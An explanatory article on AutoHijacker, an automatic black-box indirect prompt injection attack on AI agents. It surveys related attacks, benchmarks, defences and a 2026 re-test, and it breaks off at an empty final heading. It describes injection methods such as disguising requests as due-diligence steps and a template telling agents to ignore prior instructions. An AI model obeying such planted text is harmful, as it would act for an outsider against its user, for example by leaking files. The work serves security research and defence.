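# AutoHijacker: an automatic indirect prompt injection attack on black-box AI agents

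## Indirect prompt injection and the attacker's problem

AutoHijacker is an automatic attack on AI agents, which are language models that carry out a user's task by calling tools such as email, files or a browser. It uses a language model to write text that diverts an agent from what its user asked for. The attacker plants this text in data the agent will read, and never talks to the agent directly. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Xiaogeng Liu, Somesh Jha, Patrick McDaniel, Bo Li and Chaowei Xiao wrote the paper, *AutoHijacker: Automatic Indirect Prompt Injection Against Black-box LLM Agents*, and posted it on OpenReview, a website that many machine learning conferences use for peer review.

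AutoHijacker's publication status is partly unclear. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) and *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) both cite it as published on OpenReview in 2025. Neither citation gives a month or names a conference that accepted it, so a submission to ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference, and any decision on it remain unconfirmed. The paper probably had no early arXiv version, since it was not among the sixteen preprints listed on 18 March 2025 on the first author's page, *Xiaogeng Liu*, in the computer science bibliography dblp. All five authors also worked on the better-documented *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), presented at ICLR 2025, which automates jailbreaking, where the person talking to a model tries to make it break its own rules. AutoHijacker has not become a standard point of comparison. Even *AutoDojo* (2026),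 a later attack paper that shares Xiao as an author, compares its attack with four earlier ones that adapt to their target, but not with AutoHijacker.

### How planted text redirects an agent

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks the loop in which an agent works into steps. The developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the user's request go into the model's context, which is the text the model reads before it writes. The model then writes a tool call, which contains the name of a tool and its parameters. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model reads all of it again before choosing its next call. Markers show where each piece of the context came from, but the model processes everything as one sequence, and nothing makes it give the user's sentence more authority than a sentence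 from a web page.

The default agent prompt printed in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) is a single page of text. It opens by describing the model as a helpful agent, gives the user's name and email address, lists the tools, and sets a format in which thoughts, actions and observations alternate until the model reaches an answer. The user's question is near the end, and the record of the agent's work, including tool results, is added below it. Any instructions an outsider has written into an email therefore appear after the user's request. This may help the attacker, since, according to Wang and colleagues, many hand-written injections exploit a model's tendency to favour instructions that are recent or sound authoritative.

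Suppose a user asks an AI agent to summarise an email from a colleague. The email is about a project deadline, and its last line asks whoever handles the mailbox to put a lunch on Thursday's calendar. A human secretary would mention the lunch in the summary and leave the calendar alone, because the boss only asked for a summary. The agent receives the user's request and the colleague's request in the same form, and it has a working calendar tool. If it books the lunch, someone other than its user has steered it. That booking is harmless, but an email could also tell the agent to forward confidential documents, an example that Cai and colleagues give.

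*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical blog that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released in January 2025, treats this as a new form of an old weakness in computer security, the failure to clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. An agent that ignored every instruction it found in data would be safer but much less useful because, as Wang and colleagues point out, users often want the agent to act on what it reads. For instance, they may want it to follow a configuration file or take different steps depending on what a document says.

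Chen and colleagues found some evidence of what happens inside a model when an injection works. They examined attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier text when it produces the next piece, in 90 attack cases on one model, Qwen3.5-27B. Successful injections drew more attention than failed ones, mostly in layers 31 to 47. Blocking attention to the planted text in those layers changed the agent's tool calls in 9 of 28 successful attacks, compared with 4 of 28 for early layers and 3 of 28 for late ones. Artificially raising attention to the planted text changed the outcome in 15 of 32 failed attacks. Attention to the injection therefore seems to partly explain why attacks succeed. But blocking it left the tool calls unchanged in most of the successful attacks, and 28 cases from a single model are weak evidence for a general account.

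### What the attacker controls and what counts as success

The attacker in this setting is fairly weak. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes the minimum requirement as the ability to place content somewhere the agent will look, such as a web page, an email or a database record, with no access to the channel between user and agent. Chen and colleagues give a precise threat model in which the attacker controls one external source that the agent will read during its task and can replace that source's content. The user is honest, and the attacker sees neither the user's instruction nor the system prompt. The attack is also black-box, meaning that the attacker has no access to the model's weights or to its internal states while it runs.

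The attacker may see the agent's tool calls and their results. This assumption is generous for someone who emails a stranger's assistant, but more realistic for someone who first tests the attack on their own copy of the same agent.

In the notation of Chen and colleagues, the user's instruction is $\tau$, the agent's actions are $a_1, a_2, \dots$ and the tool results are $o_1, o_2, \dots$. The agent, a model with weights $\theta$, picks each action from everything that has come before:

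$$a_t = \mathcal{A}_\theta(\tau, a_{1:t-1}, o_{1:t-1})$$

The attacker wants a particular action $a$, for example an email to a given address, and replaces one tool result with an injection $p$, the planted text. The aim is to find the text that makes the target action most likely to occur anywhere in the run of $T$ steps:

$$\max_{p} \Pr\left[a \in \{a_1, \dots, a_T\} \mid o_t = p\right]$$

This formula comes from IterInject, not AutoHijacker, but it states the problem that black-box attacks of this type share. The problem is hard for two reasons. First, the attacker has to choose $p$ without knowing $\tau$, so a good injection must work for whatever the user asked. Second, $a$ is a specific action, so the attack fails if the model follows the injection but calls the wrong tool or writes to the wrong address.

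### How AgentDojo measures an attack

Most of the numbers in this field come from AgentDojo, a test environment that researchers at ETH Zurich released in 2024. As CAISI describes it, AgentDojo simulates four settings (an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack and banking), each with its own tools. Each test case pairs a user task with an injection task. The agent starts on the user task, encounters the planted text in the data, and counts as hijacked if it completes the injection task. The injection tasks that CAISI lists range from sending a harmless email to an untrusted recipient to emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and sending the user a ransom demand. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, note that AgentDojo determines success by fixed checks on the tools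 the agent used and the state it left behind, so no human or model has to judge whether an attack worked.

The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. A second measure, user-task utility, is the share in which the agent still finishes the user's task despite the injection. Utility matters for defences because an agent that refused all work would never be hijacked but would be useless. It matters for attacks because a user who gets the expected summary has less reason to check what else the agent did. Chen and colleagues therefore also count the cases in which both tasks succeed, which can fall even as the attack success rate rises. Against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the earlier automatic attack AgentVigil raised the attack success rate from the 32.9% of AgentDojo's stock injections to 39.2%, but the share of cases in which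 both tasks succeeded fell from 21.0% to 16.5%, so users would probably have noticed its attacks more often.

Success rates from different papers are hard to compare, even when the papers all use AgentDojo. According to *AutoPI* (2026), the full benchmark now has 949 scenarios, 560 of them in the workspace setting, the hardest of the four for an attacker. Chen and colleagues ran 510 cases, 140 of them from the workspace. Averaged over four victim models, their attack succeeded in 11.1% of workspace cases and 53.7% of banking cases. A paper that uses a smaller share of workspace cases will therefore report a higher overall success rate for the same attack.

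Attack success rate is also usually measured with a single try per case, although a model can respond differently each time. When CAISI repeated attacks for five injection tasks 25 times each, average success rose from 57% to 80%. If every try had a 57% chance of success on every task, 25 tries would have raised the average to almost 100%, so attacks on at least one of the five tasks must have failed almost every time. An average attack success rate can therefore include both tasks on which attacks nearly always succeed and tasks on which they almost never do.

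### Attacks before AutoHijacker

The common way to attack an agent has been to write a template by hand, insert the target action and use the text unchanged on every target. Wang and colleagues collected 37 papers on prompt injection attacks up to October 2025 and found hand-written templates in 16 of them, more than any other method. These static attacks take little effort and gave the field a shared baseline, but they work poorly on newer models and other benchmarks. Chen and colleagues found that the stock injections from InjecAgent, another benchmark, succeeded in at most 3.6% of cases on any of four 2026 models. *AutoPI* reports that AgentDojo's stock template, used unchanged on a different benchmark, succeeded in none of that benchmark's 41 scenarios.

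A low success rate for template attacks is weak evidence that a model is safe, though. The strongest known attack succeeded in only 11% of cases against the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against that model, using a random subset of the workspace user tasks. On the tasks they had held back, the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although nobody had designed them for those settings. The model already had this weakness, but finding it took people who adapted their text to the model. The best argument for automating this work is that expert teams are slow and expensive, and someone has to assemble one again for each new model.

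One way to automate this is with a gradient-based attack, which starts from the output the attacker wants and computes how changing each token of the injection (a token is a word or a fragment of one) would affect the likelihood of that output. It swaps in tokens that help and repeats the calculation many times. *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models*, which dblp lists under 2024, had already used this approach. Liu and Xiao, who also worked on AutoHijacker, wrote it with Zhiyuan Yu, Yizhe Zhang and Ning Zhang. "Universal" means that an injection is meant to work across many different requests. Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, so an attacker can use this method on a model whose weights are public, but not on a commercial model offered only as an online service. Many agents run on models of that second kind.

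Lacking access to a model's gradients handicaps an attacker less than one might expect. Hofer and colleagues adapted GCG, a well-known gradient method, and TAP, a black-box search method in which a language model proposes and refines candidate texts. TAP did better on 80 AgentDojo task pairs. In their paper, published in June 2026, well after AutoHijacker, they still considered automated injection against agents underexplored.

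A black-box attacker lacks a useful signal. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramer explain why methods for automatic jailbreaking do not simply carry over to injection. A jailbreak needs the model to become generally compliant, and a half-compliant answer shows the attacker that the text is on the right track. An injection has to produce one specific tool call with the correct parameters, so it either succeeds or fails, and randomly chosen text almost never succeeds. Because of this sparse feedback, an attacker who has failed a hundred times still has no indication of which texts came close or what to change.

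AutoHijacker aims to fill that gap with an attack that needs no access to the model's internals, writes its own injections instead of using a fixed template, and can improve even when nearly every trial fails. To cope with such sparse feedback, it learns from batches of trials and keeps a memory of past attempts. The 2026 paper *IterInject*, however, still groups AutoHijacker with methods that depend on "sparse or binary feedback signals".

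## How AutoHijacker learns and writes injections

AutoHijacker's attacker model writes injections, the attacker tries them on an agent, and the results are stored in an attack memory that guides the model's next injections. In *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection*, Hou, Hou and colleagues (2026) call this "a trainable attack memory" and group AutoHijacker with the few methods that apply what they learn in one case to others. Most adaptive attacks instead improve by repeatedly querying the same target.

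Hou and colleagues re-ran AutoHijacker as a comparison for their own attack, SAVOR, and counted every run of the victim agent. They report when the memory changes and how many trials contribute to it. They print SAVOR's prompts but not AutoHijacker's. Other parts of the design remain unconfirmed because they do not report which language models the original used, whether a separate model scored the attempts, how many trials made up a batch, what a memory entry contains, or how the attacker model finds entries that suit a new case.

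### Why batches help with sparse feedback

Testing an injection once, revising it and keeping whichever version does better works badly when the only result is success or failure and most trials fail.

In a hypothetical example, injection A works in 10% of cases and injection B in 30%. The attacker tries each once, on independent cases. Both fail 63% of the time and both succeed 3% of the time, so in 66% of comparisons the attacker gets the same result twice and learns nothing about which is better. B alone succeeds in 27% of comparisons and A alone in 7%, so even when the results differ, about one comparison in five favours the worse injection. An attacker who revises text this way will often discard improvements and keep changes that made the injection worse.

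If the attacker tries each injection on 20 cases, A succeeds twice on average and B six times. B succeeds more often than A about 93% of the time, the two tie about 4% of the time, and A succeeds more often about 3% of the time. This requires 40 runs of the victim agent instead of 2.

That calculation treats a batch as one injection tried on many cases. A batch could also hold many different injections, each tried once. If each of 20 injections has a 10% chance of working, at least one works 88% of the time. The attacker model would then usually have a success and could look for what distinguishes it from the failures. It is unclear which kind of batch AutoHijacker uses, and it may use both.

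Neither kind of batch helps much when almost every injection fails. An injection with a 1% success rate has an 82% chance of failing all 20 trials, and the attacker then can't tell it from a useless one. A method that learns by counting successes therefore needs either very large batches or initial injections that already succeed occasionally.

### How the memory grows

In the re-test, Hou and colleagues started from attacks that had already been run. They used Agent Security Bench (ASB), a benchmark with ten agents for different professional domains. Each test case gives the agent an additional tool that the attacker wants it to call, and the attack succeeds if the agent calls it. They set aside 320 of these attacker tools for training, 40 for validation and 40 for the final test, with no overlap.

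The first round built AutoHijacker's memory from 1,600 existing records, one for each of five stock attack styles on each of the 320 training tools, so it needed no new runs of the victim. Hou and colleagues call the training setting "white-box", meaning that training may draw on the victim's written reasoning and the full record of its actions. Their list of what the attacker can see does not include weights or gradients. They do not report how much of the victim's reasoning and action record AutoHijacker's memory used.

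In each of the next four rounds, AutoHijacker generated one injection per training tool, ran the victim once on each, and updated its memory with the results. These rounds added 1,280 victim runs, for a total of 2,880. The researchers froze the memory after the fifth round.

The final test used 200 cases, pairing each of the 40 unseen tools with five user tasks. For each case, AutoHijacker generated one injection and the victim agent ran once. No result went back into the memory, so a failure on one case could not improve the injection for the next. Under the study's threat model, an attacker writing an injection may use the user's instruction, the agent's public role, the tool's name and description, and the goal of the attack.

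Most of the expense comes from building the memory before the attack. The evidence in the memory amounts to about 14 victim runs for every test case, although an attacker could reuse it on any number of further cases. Writing the injections cost about $0.00009 per test case on ASB at the token prices Hou and colleagues assumed, excluding the cost of building the memory.

This schedule comes from the re-test by Hou and colleagues, who gave AutoHijacker, AgentVigil and two other methods the same five rounds so that each learned from the same number of victim runs. Each method kept its own way of starting and updating, and Hou and colleagues state that the shared schedule does not make the learning algorithms identical. The schedule may also have changed how AutoHijacker works, because after the first round each new injection ran only once, against one tool. If the original method scores an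 injection by its average over many cases, as in the first version of the illustration, the re-test omitted that averaging, and AutoHijacker would have had to learn from 320 single results per round.

### What other attacks keep in memory

Among related attacks, the jailbreak attack AutoDAN-Turbo is the closest to AutoHijacker in authorship. Liu and colleagues designed it to discover as many jailbreak strategies as possible without a human-supplied list of candidates, though it can also use human-devised strategies if a user adds them. It therefore accumulates general approaches that the attacker model can apply to new requests.

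The shared authorship makes it plausible that AutoHijacker's memory is the same thing transferred to agents, but doesn't establish it. An injection attack also lacks the partial successes that guide a jailbreak, so it has to learn from a few full successes among many failures.

AgentVigil (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps a pool of injection templates. It is a fuzzer, a program that security testers use to feed software many varied inputs until something breaks. It scores each template, or "seed", uses the scores to choose seeds, and alters the chosen ones to produce new candidates. It chooses them with Monte Carlo tree search, which runs most of its trials on the branches that have done best so far while still sampling the others. The version that Hou and colleagues ran scored its seeds on the 1,600 existing records, then tested altered ones for four rounds.

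The main difference between the two attacks is that, in the final test, AgentVigil used a template its search had selected, while AutoHijacker generated an injection with the help of its memory. A good template is easy to test in advance because the attacker already knows most of the text. A generated injection can fit the case more closely, for instance by connecting the attacker's tool to the agent's job, but its quality depends on whether the memory provides useful guidance for that case and whether the attacker model uses it well.

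In a May 2025 paper, Wang, Siu and colleagues presented AgentVigil as the first automated black-box framework of its kind. The citations to AutoHijacker give only the year 2025, so it is unclear from them which came first. This makes the claim doubtful, though nothing shows it to be false.

The seed bank in IterInject, the 2026 attack by Chen and colleagues, is something between a pool of templates and a library of strategies. Each entry describes a disguise, such as making the injection look like part of a configuration file or a step in recovering from an error. IterInject keeps a running score for each disguise and tries the highest-scoring ones first. The scores carry over between targets, so a disguise that worked on one target is tried early on the next. After a fixed number of seeds, IterInject also writes a new one based on patterns in its accumulated failures.

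That last step addresses a weakness of any memory that ranks entries by past success. Such a memory can keep favoring a few approaches that worked early, and it may not contain the one a new target requires. It isn't known whether AutoHijacker has a comparable way to avoid reusing the same approaches.

### Getting more out of each failure

Batches address sparse feedback by collecting more of it, while IterInject aims to extract more information from each trial. Chen and colleagues describe a loop in which the system injects the text, observes what the agent does, diagnoses the outcome and refines the text, until the attack succeeds or the budget runs out. If an agent follows an injection but sends the email to the wrong address, a success-or-failure signal is the same as if the agent had ignored the injection. A diagnosis can distinguish these two failures, which need different fixes.

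To diagnose a failure, the attacker has to see at least some of what the agent did, such as its tool calls, which usually means testing on their own copy of the agent. Otherwise, the attacker may learn only whether the agent took the desired action. Counting successes over a batch still works with just that information, provided the attacker can run enough trials.

AutoInject, by Chen, Zhang and Tramer, changes the feedback in another way. It uses reinforcement learning to train a small language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to write a short piece of text that the attacker appends to the injection. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights so that outputs with a high reward become more likely. A reward for success alone would almost always be zero early in training, so AutoInject uses a learned comparison between each candidate and the best one so far. The training also rewards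 text that leaves the agent able to finish the user's task.

This kind of comparison can guide the attacker before any injection has worked, which a count of successes cannot do. But the learned judgement may be wrong, and training may then favour text that scores well without bringing the agent closer to the target action. A batch of real trials is slower and more expensive, but it measures actual success. On AgentDojo, the small model's injections compromised agents running on GPT-5 Nano, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so an attacker can write effective injections with a small model trained for the task.

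AutoInject stores what it learns in the attacker model's weights, whereas AutoHijacker, at least as Hou and colleagues ran it, stores it in a memory outside the model. An external memory suits an attacker who rents a commercial model and cannot change its weights. It should also be easier to move to a newer attacker model, although nobody appears to have tested this with AutoHijacker.

### Attacking with few or no further queries

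A memory matters most when an attacker gets only one attempt. *AutoPI* compares the first-attempt success of several attacks, though not AutoHijacker. The untrained starting text succeeded in 10.4% of scenarios. PIMiner, which draws on a library of strategies collected beforehand, succeeded in 31.9%, and CtH, whose attacker model was trained with reinforcement learning, in 42.6%. Prior learning thus tripled or quadrupled the success rate. PIMiner's figure is probably inflated, because it built its library on the same benchmark and against the same victim model. CtH trained on a related benchmark and other victims, so its result is better evidence that learning carries over.

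Repeated attempts can make up for a lack of training. The AutoPI attack trains nothing in advance and starts every scenario from the benchmark's own text. Given the same total computing budget as the other attacks, including training, one version of AutoPI reached 68.2%, the second-highest result in the main comparison. An attacker who can query the victim freely may therefore have little need for a memory like AutoHijacker's. The memory is more useful to an attacker who plants a document and waits for a stranger's agent to read it.

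### Relying on a language model to do the search

AutoHijacker also assumes that a language model can improve an attack by reading about earlier attempts, without using gradients to choose which words to change. The best support for this is a comparison by Hofer and colleagues, in which TAP, a search run by a language model, reached an attack success rate of 45.2% and beat the gradient-based GCG. This result supports using a language model for the search, but it doesn't show how much AutoHijacker's trainable memory adds, because TAP has no such memory.

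In the same experiments, attacks that Hofer and colleagues developed on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. If AutoHijacker builds its memory by attacking a cheap local model, the lessons may therefore not apply to the commercial agent that is the attacker's real target. Chen, Zhang and Tramer did achieve transfer to unseen models with AutoInject, which they designed to produce text that works across many targets.

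The choice of attacker model also matters. *AutoDojo* predicts that its attack will grow stronger as the optimising model becomes more capable. In a test of SAVOR, Hou and colleagues kept the selected strategies fixed and changed only the model that turned them into injections. On ASB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded in 84.5% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 63.0%. On their second benchmark, where the agent's tools really run, the order reversed, with 81.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 88.3% for GPT-5.4-mini. The second gap is only 4 cases out of 60 and could be chance, but the first is 43 out of 200. The same stored advice can therefore produce a much weaker attack when a different model writes the injection, so a score for AutoHijacker reflects its attacker model as well as its memory.

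## What the tests of AutoHijacker found

The results of the AutoHijacker paper's own tests remain unconfirmed, including the success rates, the benchmarks and victim models used, and the attacks it was compared with. It is also unclear whether the tests included ablations, which remove one component to see how far the success rate falls. Without ablations, nobody can tell whether the batches or the memory make the attack work, or whether a capable language model would write equally good injections without either. Any scores from 2025 would describe older models, and the failed transfer to GPT-5 that Hofer and colleagues observed is a reason not to assume that they still hold.

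Most later attack papers don't use AutoHijacker as a comparison, so the detailed measurements of it come from Hou and colleagues, who ran it against three recent models in 2026 while testing their own attack, SAVOR.

### SAVOR and the two benchmarks

Like AutoHijacker, SAVOR learns from trial runs and freezes its memory before the real attack, but it turns results into advice differently. A language model reads the successful injections and notes how each one presented its request. It separately reads the failures, along with a record of what the agent did, and notes why the agent did not comply. SAVOR then writes three sets of advice for each combination of agent and topic, one based on the successes, one on the failures and one on both. It tries all three on validation cases and stores the set that works best. For a new case, it selects or combines pieces of stored advice and writes one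 injection.

Agent Security Bench (ASB) uses simulated tools that return fixed outputs. Its released code puts the attacker's tool into every stage of the agent's workflow, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that this inflates the success rate. The code also adds the injection to every tool result except the last, so the agent may read it several times. Every attack in the comparison benefits from this setup, so the differences between attacks are more informative than the absolute scores.

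OpenClaw-IPI, which the same researchers built, is stricter. Its mock tools run and change the state of a workspace, though the records are invented. The injection appears in exactly one tool result, and the agent's instructions warn that tool results may contain malicious text. An attack succeeds only if the execution record shows the required action on the required target, with the right fields changed. If the agent only discusses the injection, or a technical crash occurs, the attack counts as failed.

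The full OpenClaw-IPI benchmark combines 20 tasks in law, finance, security operations and software operations with 30 attack goals and five injection styles, for 3,000 cases. Training used 480 of them. The test set pairs three unseen attack goals with all 20 tasks, for 60 cases. Two of the three tools needed in the test also appeared in training, so OpenClaw-IPI mainly measures whether an attack can pursue new goals with familiar tools, while ASB measures whether an attack can get the agent to call unfamiliar tools.

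AutoHijacker, SAVOR and the other attacks that learn in advance got one victim run per test case. IterInject and RedAgent, which improve during the attack, got five. RedAgent is a jailbreak method that Hou and colleagues adapted to injection.

Every test used one of two defences. Delimiter encloses the user's task in markers and tells the agent to follow only what is between them. Instructional Prevention tells the agent to disregard commands that do not come from the user. Both are prompt-level defences, which change the text the model reads but not the model or its tools. The re-test didn't include an agent without a defence, so it doesn't fill the gap in the AutoHijacker paper's own results.

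### AutoHijacker's scores

The simplest comparison is with Combined Attack, a template that states that the task is complete and tells the agent to ignore its earlier instructions and use only a particular tool. Because the template is static, AutoHijacker's lead over it roughly measures how much a language model and a trained memory add together. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the two defences.

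| Benchmark | Victim model | Combined Attack | AutoHijacker | SAVOR |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent Security Bench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0% | 55.0% | 80.3% |
| Agent Security Bench | Qwen3.5-Flash | 28.3% | 38.8% | 57.8% |
| Agent Security Bench | GPT-5.4-mini | 47.0% | 49.2% | 56.5% |
| OpenClaw-IPI | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.7% | 59.2% | 82.5% |
| OpenClaw-IPI | Qwen3.5-Flash | 26.7% | 53.3% | 60.8% |
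| OpenClaw-IPI | GPT-5.4-mini | 38.3% | 33.3% | 49.2% |

AutoHijacker beat the fixed template in five of the six settings. Its average lead over the template was about 6 points on ASB and 13 on OpenClaw-IPI, compared with about 23 and 29 for SAVOR.

On ASB, AutoHijacker ranked seventh of eight attacks against two of the victim models and sixth against GPT-5.4-mini. It did better on OpenClaw-IPI, where it ranked second against Qwen3.5-Flash, fourth against DeepSeek-V4-Flash and sixth against GPT-5.4-mini. Against Qwen3.5-Flash, it succeeded under both defences in 26 of 60 cases, compared with 27 for SAVOR.

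A-Mem, a general-purpose memory system for AI agents that Hou and colleagues converted into an attack, scored higher than AutoHijacker in four of the six settings, including all three on ASB. A memory designed for attacks therefore had no consistent advantage over a general one. But writing AutoHijacker's injections cost about a fifth as much per test case as writing A-Mem's on ASB, and less than a tenth as much on OpenClaw-IPI.

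Two matched runs on ASB illustrate how a learned attack can succeed where the template fails. The user had asked a financial analyst agent to assess the risks and returns of investing in a new sector, and the attacker wanted the agent to call a tool for verifying credit card transactions. Combined Attack told the agent to drop its work and use only that tool. The agent identified this as an injection and continued with the user's task. SAVOR presented the verification as part of the due diligence for the user's request, and the agent called the attacker's tool alongside the one it had planned to use. Hou and colleagues offer this as an interpretation of individual cases, not an estimate of how often it happens. They give no matching example for AutoHijacker, so it is unclear whether its injections work in the same way.

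### How reliable the re-test is

Each result comes from a single run, and Hou and colleagues advise reading the narrowest margins as ties. For a success rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent cases, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 60 cases and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is 6.5 percentage points, so a measured score could be 13 points too high or too low. With ASB's 200 cases, the standard error is 3.5 points.

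Averaging over two defences reduces the standard error somewhat, but less than doubling the number of cases would, because both defences faced the same cases and an attack that works under one often works under the other. If we allow for that overlap and treat the two attacks' results as independent, the gap between AutoHijacker and Combined Attack has a standard error of about 4 points on ASB and 7 to 8 on OpenClaw-IPI. Three of AutoHijacker's five leads are more than twice their standard error: the one against Qwen3.5-Flash on ASB, and those against Qwen3.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on OpenClaw-IPI. The other two leads could be due to chance, and so could its one loss to Combined Attack.

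Even these standard errors are probably too small, because the cases are not independent. The 60 OpenClaw-IPI cases contain only three attack goals, and if one goal suits an attack, the attack may do well on all 20 cases that share it. The ASB cases come in groups of five that share a tool. Still, SAVOR led AutoHijacker in all six settings, by about 16 points or more in four of them, and chance alone is unlikely to explain that.

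A more serious worry is that the re-test may not have run AutoHijacker at its best. Hou and colleagues had an interest in SAVOR doing well, and even researchers acting in good faith usually understand and tune their own method better than someone else's. They changed IterInject substantially when they adapted it. Their version filled in templates for its test injections and used no language model to write them, although refinement by a language model is central to the original. In Chen and colleagues' ablation on Qwen3.5-27B, IterInject succeeded in 24% of cases that called for a directly harmful action when it used disguises alone, and in 67% when it also used refinement. The re-test's IterInject score is therefore weak evidence of how well IterInject works as published.

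In the re-test, AutoHijacker still used a language model to write its test injections, but the shared training schedule may have weakened its batch learning. SAVOR learned with Qwen3.6-27B and wrote its injections with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. If AutoHijacker ran on the same models but was designed for a stronger attacker model, the re-test may underrate it.

The paper is also inconsistent about how much training AutoHijacker received. The caption of the results table labels all scores "iteration-1", which would mean a memory built only from the 1,600 existing records. According to the main text and the appendix, AutoHijacker's official score comes after five rounds. Five is almost certainly right, because the appendix repeats it in several separate accounts of the budget, and the caption fits SAVOR, whose official score comes after one round. The researchers tested all five states of AutoHijacker's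 memory but report only the last, so readers can't tell from the scores whether the memory improves with experience.

SAVOR beat AutoHijacker with fewer training runs, 1,600 against 2,880. But SAVOR's count leaves out validation, which tries three sets of advice on 200 cases and adds up to 600 runs. That brings its total to as many as 2,200, which is still fewer than AutoHijacker used, but by a much smaller margin than the training counts suggest.

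Both attacks also had an advantage that a real attacker may lack, because Hou and colleagues trained a separate memory for each defence and tested it against that same defence. They measured the effect on SAVOR by training it under Delimiter and testing it under Instructional Prevention, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the victim. Its success rate was 72.5% on ASB and 68.3% on OpenClaw-IPI, compared with 76.0% and 83.3% when it was trained under Instructional Prevention. They did not run this test on AutoHijacker, whose scores could fall by a similar amount against a defence it had not been trained on.

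### What the re-test can tell about memory

No experiment in the re-test removes only AutoHijacker's memory. The closest evidence comes from SAVOR's ablations, which used DeepSeek-V4-Flash under Delimiter. Removing the component that edits and merges stored advice lowered success from 84.5% to 80.5% on ASB and from 81.7% to 78.3% on OpenClaw-IPI. These drops amount to 8 of 200 cases and 2 of 60, so this kind of memory upkeep seems to contribute little after one round. But the ablation kept the advice, so it does not show how an attack would perform with none stored.

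The content of the advice mattered more, at least on one benchmark. On OpenClaw-IPI, SAVOR did 15 points worse whether it used only lessons from successes or only lessons from failures, while advice based on both matched the full method. On ASB, either source alone came within 2 points of the full method, and combining them for every case did worse, at 79.0%. An attack memory that stores only successes could therefore do well on one benchmark and badly on another. AutoHijacker's uneven scores may partly depend on whether its memory keeps both failures and successes in a usable form, but nobody has tested this.

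Training SAVOR beyond the second round did not help it much on ASB. Its success rate on training cases was 74.1% in the second round and 75.6%, 76.9% and 75.9% in the next three. Between 21% and 25% of cases changed outcome each time, but new successes and new failures almost cancelled out. If AutoHijacker's memory behaves similarly, its four extra rounds may have helped very little.

### How varied the successful attacks are

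Two attacks can have the same success rate even if one hijacks the agent in many ways and the other repeats a single trick. *AutoPI* therefore reports technique coverage, the share of known injection techniques that succeeded at least once.

The list of techniques comes from PIATLAS, a taxonomy that sorts injections by how the attacker constructs the text. Some injections appear to come from a different source, for example, and others give the model reasons to comply. The version used has six classes, divided into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. AutoPI's attacker model writes an injection for every sub-technique, then revises the ones that fail using comments from a second language model that judges them. This requires many attempts per case and knowledge of the user's task, so it suits a developer testing an agent better than an outsider who gets only one attempt.

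The argument for coverage is that an agent is only as safe as its weakest point. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of all technique classes, $S$ the classes that a test covers, and $R_c$ the share of cases in which the agent withstands the best attack from class $c$. Then

$$\min_{c \in S} R_c \ge \min_{c \in \mathcal{C}} R_c$$

A test that omits the class of attack an agent resists least will make the agent look safer than it is. *AutoPI* cites a case in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts, but in only 36% when the attacker was limited to text that imitates a new turn in the conversation. The general attacker could have used that technique too, but evidently did not pursue it far enough.

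On AgentDojo, with Qwen3.6-35B as the victim, the full version of AutoPI succeeded with more than 90% of the techniques, a wider range than any rival attack, which reached at most 65%. But one rival, CtH, had the highest success rate when the attacks used the same amount of compute.

Repetition also limits what a defender can learn from an attack. Developers train models on successful injections to make the models more resistant. In one experiment described in *AutoPI*, the training attacks clustered around two templates, and adding them to the training data raised the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%.

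AutoHijacker's memory could plausibly push it towards repetition, but how varied its attacks are is unknown. Its 55% success rate against DeepSeek-V4-Flash on ASB might come from one disguise that works in about half the cases or from a dozen that each work in a few. A developer could block one disguise far more easily than a dozen.

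## How defences hold up against automatic attacks

Developers can defend an agent by changing the wording of its prompt, screening the data it reads, training the model, or adding safeguards to the software that runs its tool calls. An automatic attack learns from successful injections, so how much it can learn about a defence depends on where the defence acts.

### Where defences act

The simplest defences only add text to the prompt. Some put markers around tool results, and others repeat the user's request after each one. Instructional Prevention, as printed in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tells the agent, partly in capitals, not to execute commands in the part of the prompt where tool results appear. The injection still reaches the model intact, in the same sequence of text as the warning. Each trial therefore gives the attacker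 some evidence about which ways of presenting a request get the agent to follow it despite the warning.

A detector screens tool results before the agent reads them. Most detectors are small classifiers that score each piece of text and remove whatever looks like an injection. DataFilter instead uses a language model that reads the user's request alongside the tool result and removes anything it classifies as injected. An injection has to get past the detector and still steer the agent. An attacker who sees only success or failure can't tell whether a failed injection was stopped by the detector or failed to steer the agent. But a successful injection must have done both, so the attacker can build on it.

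Developers can also train the model to ignore instructions in data. The model learns this from examples, so it may be less resistant to injections unlike those in its training, and an adaptive attack can search for such injections.

System designs limit what the agent can do once it has read untrusted data, and most of them don't need to recognise an injection. Some limit the agent to certain tools based only on the user's request. Others track where each parameter of a tool call came from, and might block a payment because the account number came from an email. Rewording the injection doesn't help against a correct rule, so the attacker has to find a mistake in the rules or a permitted action that serves the attack.

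### AutoHijacker against defences

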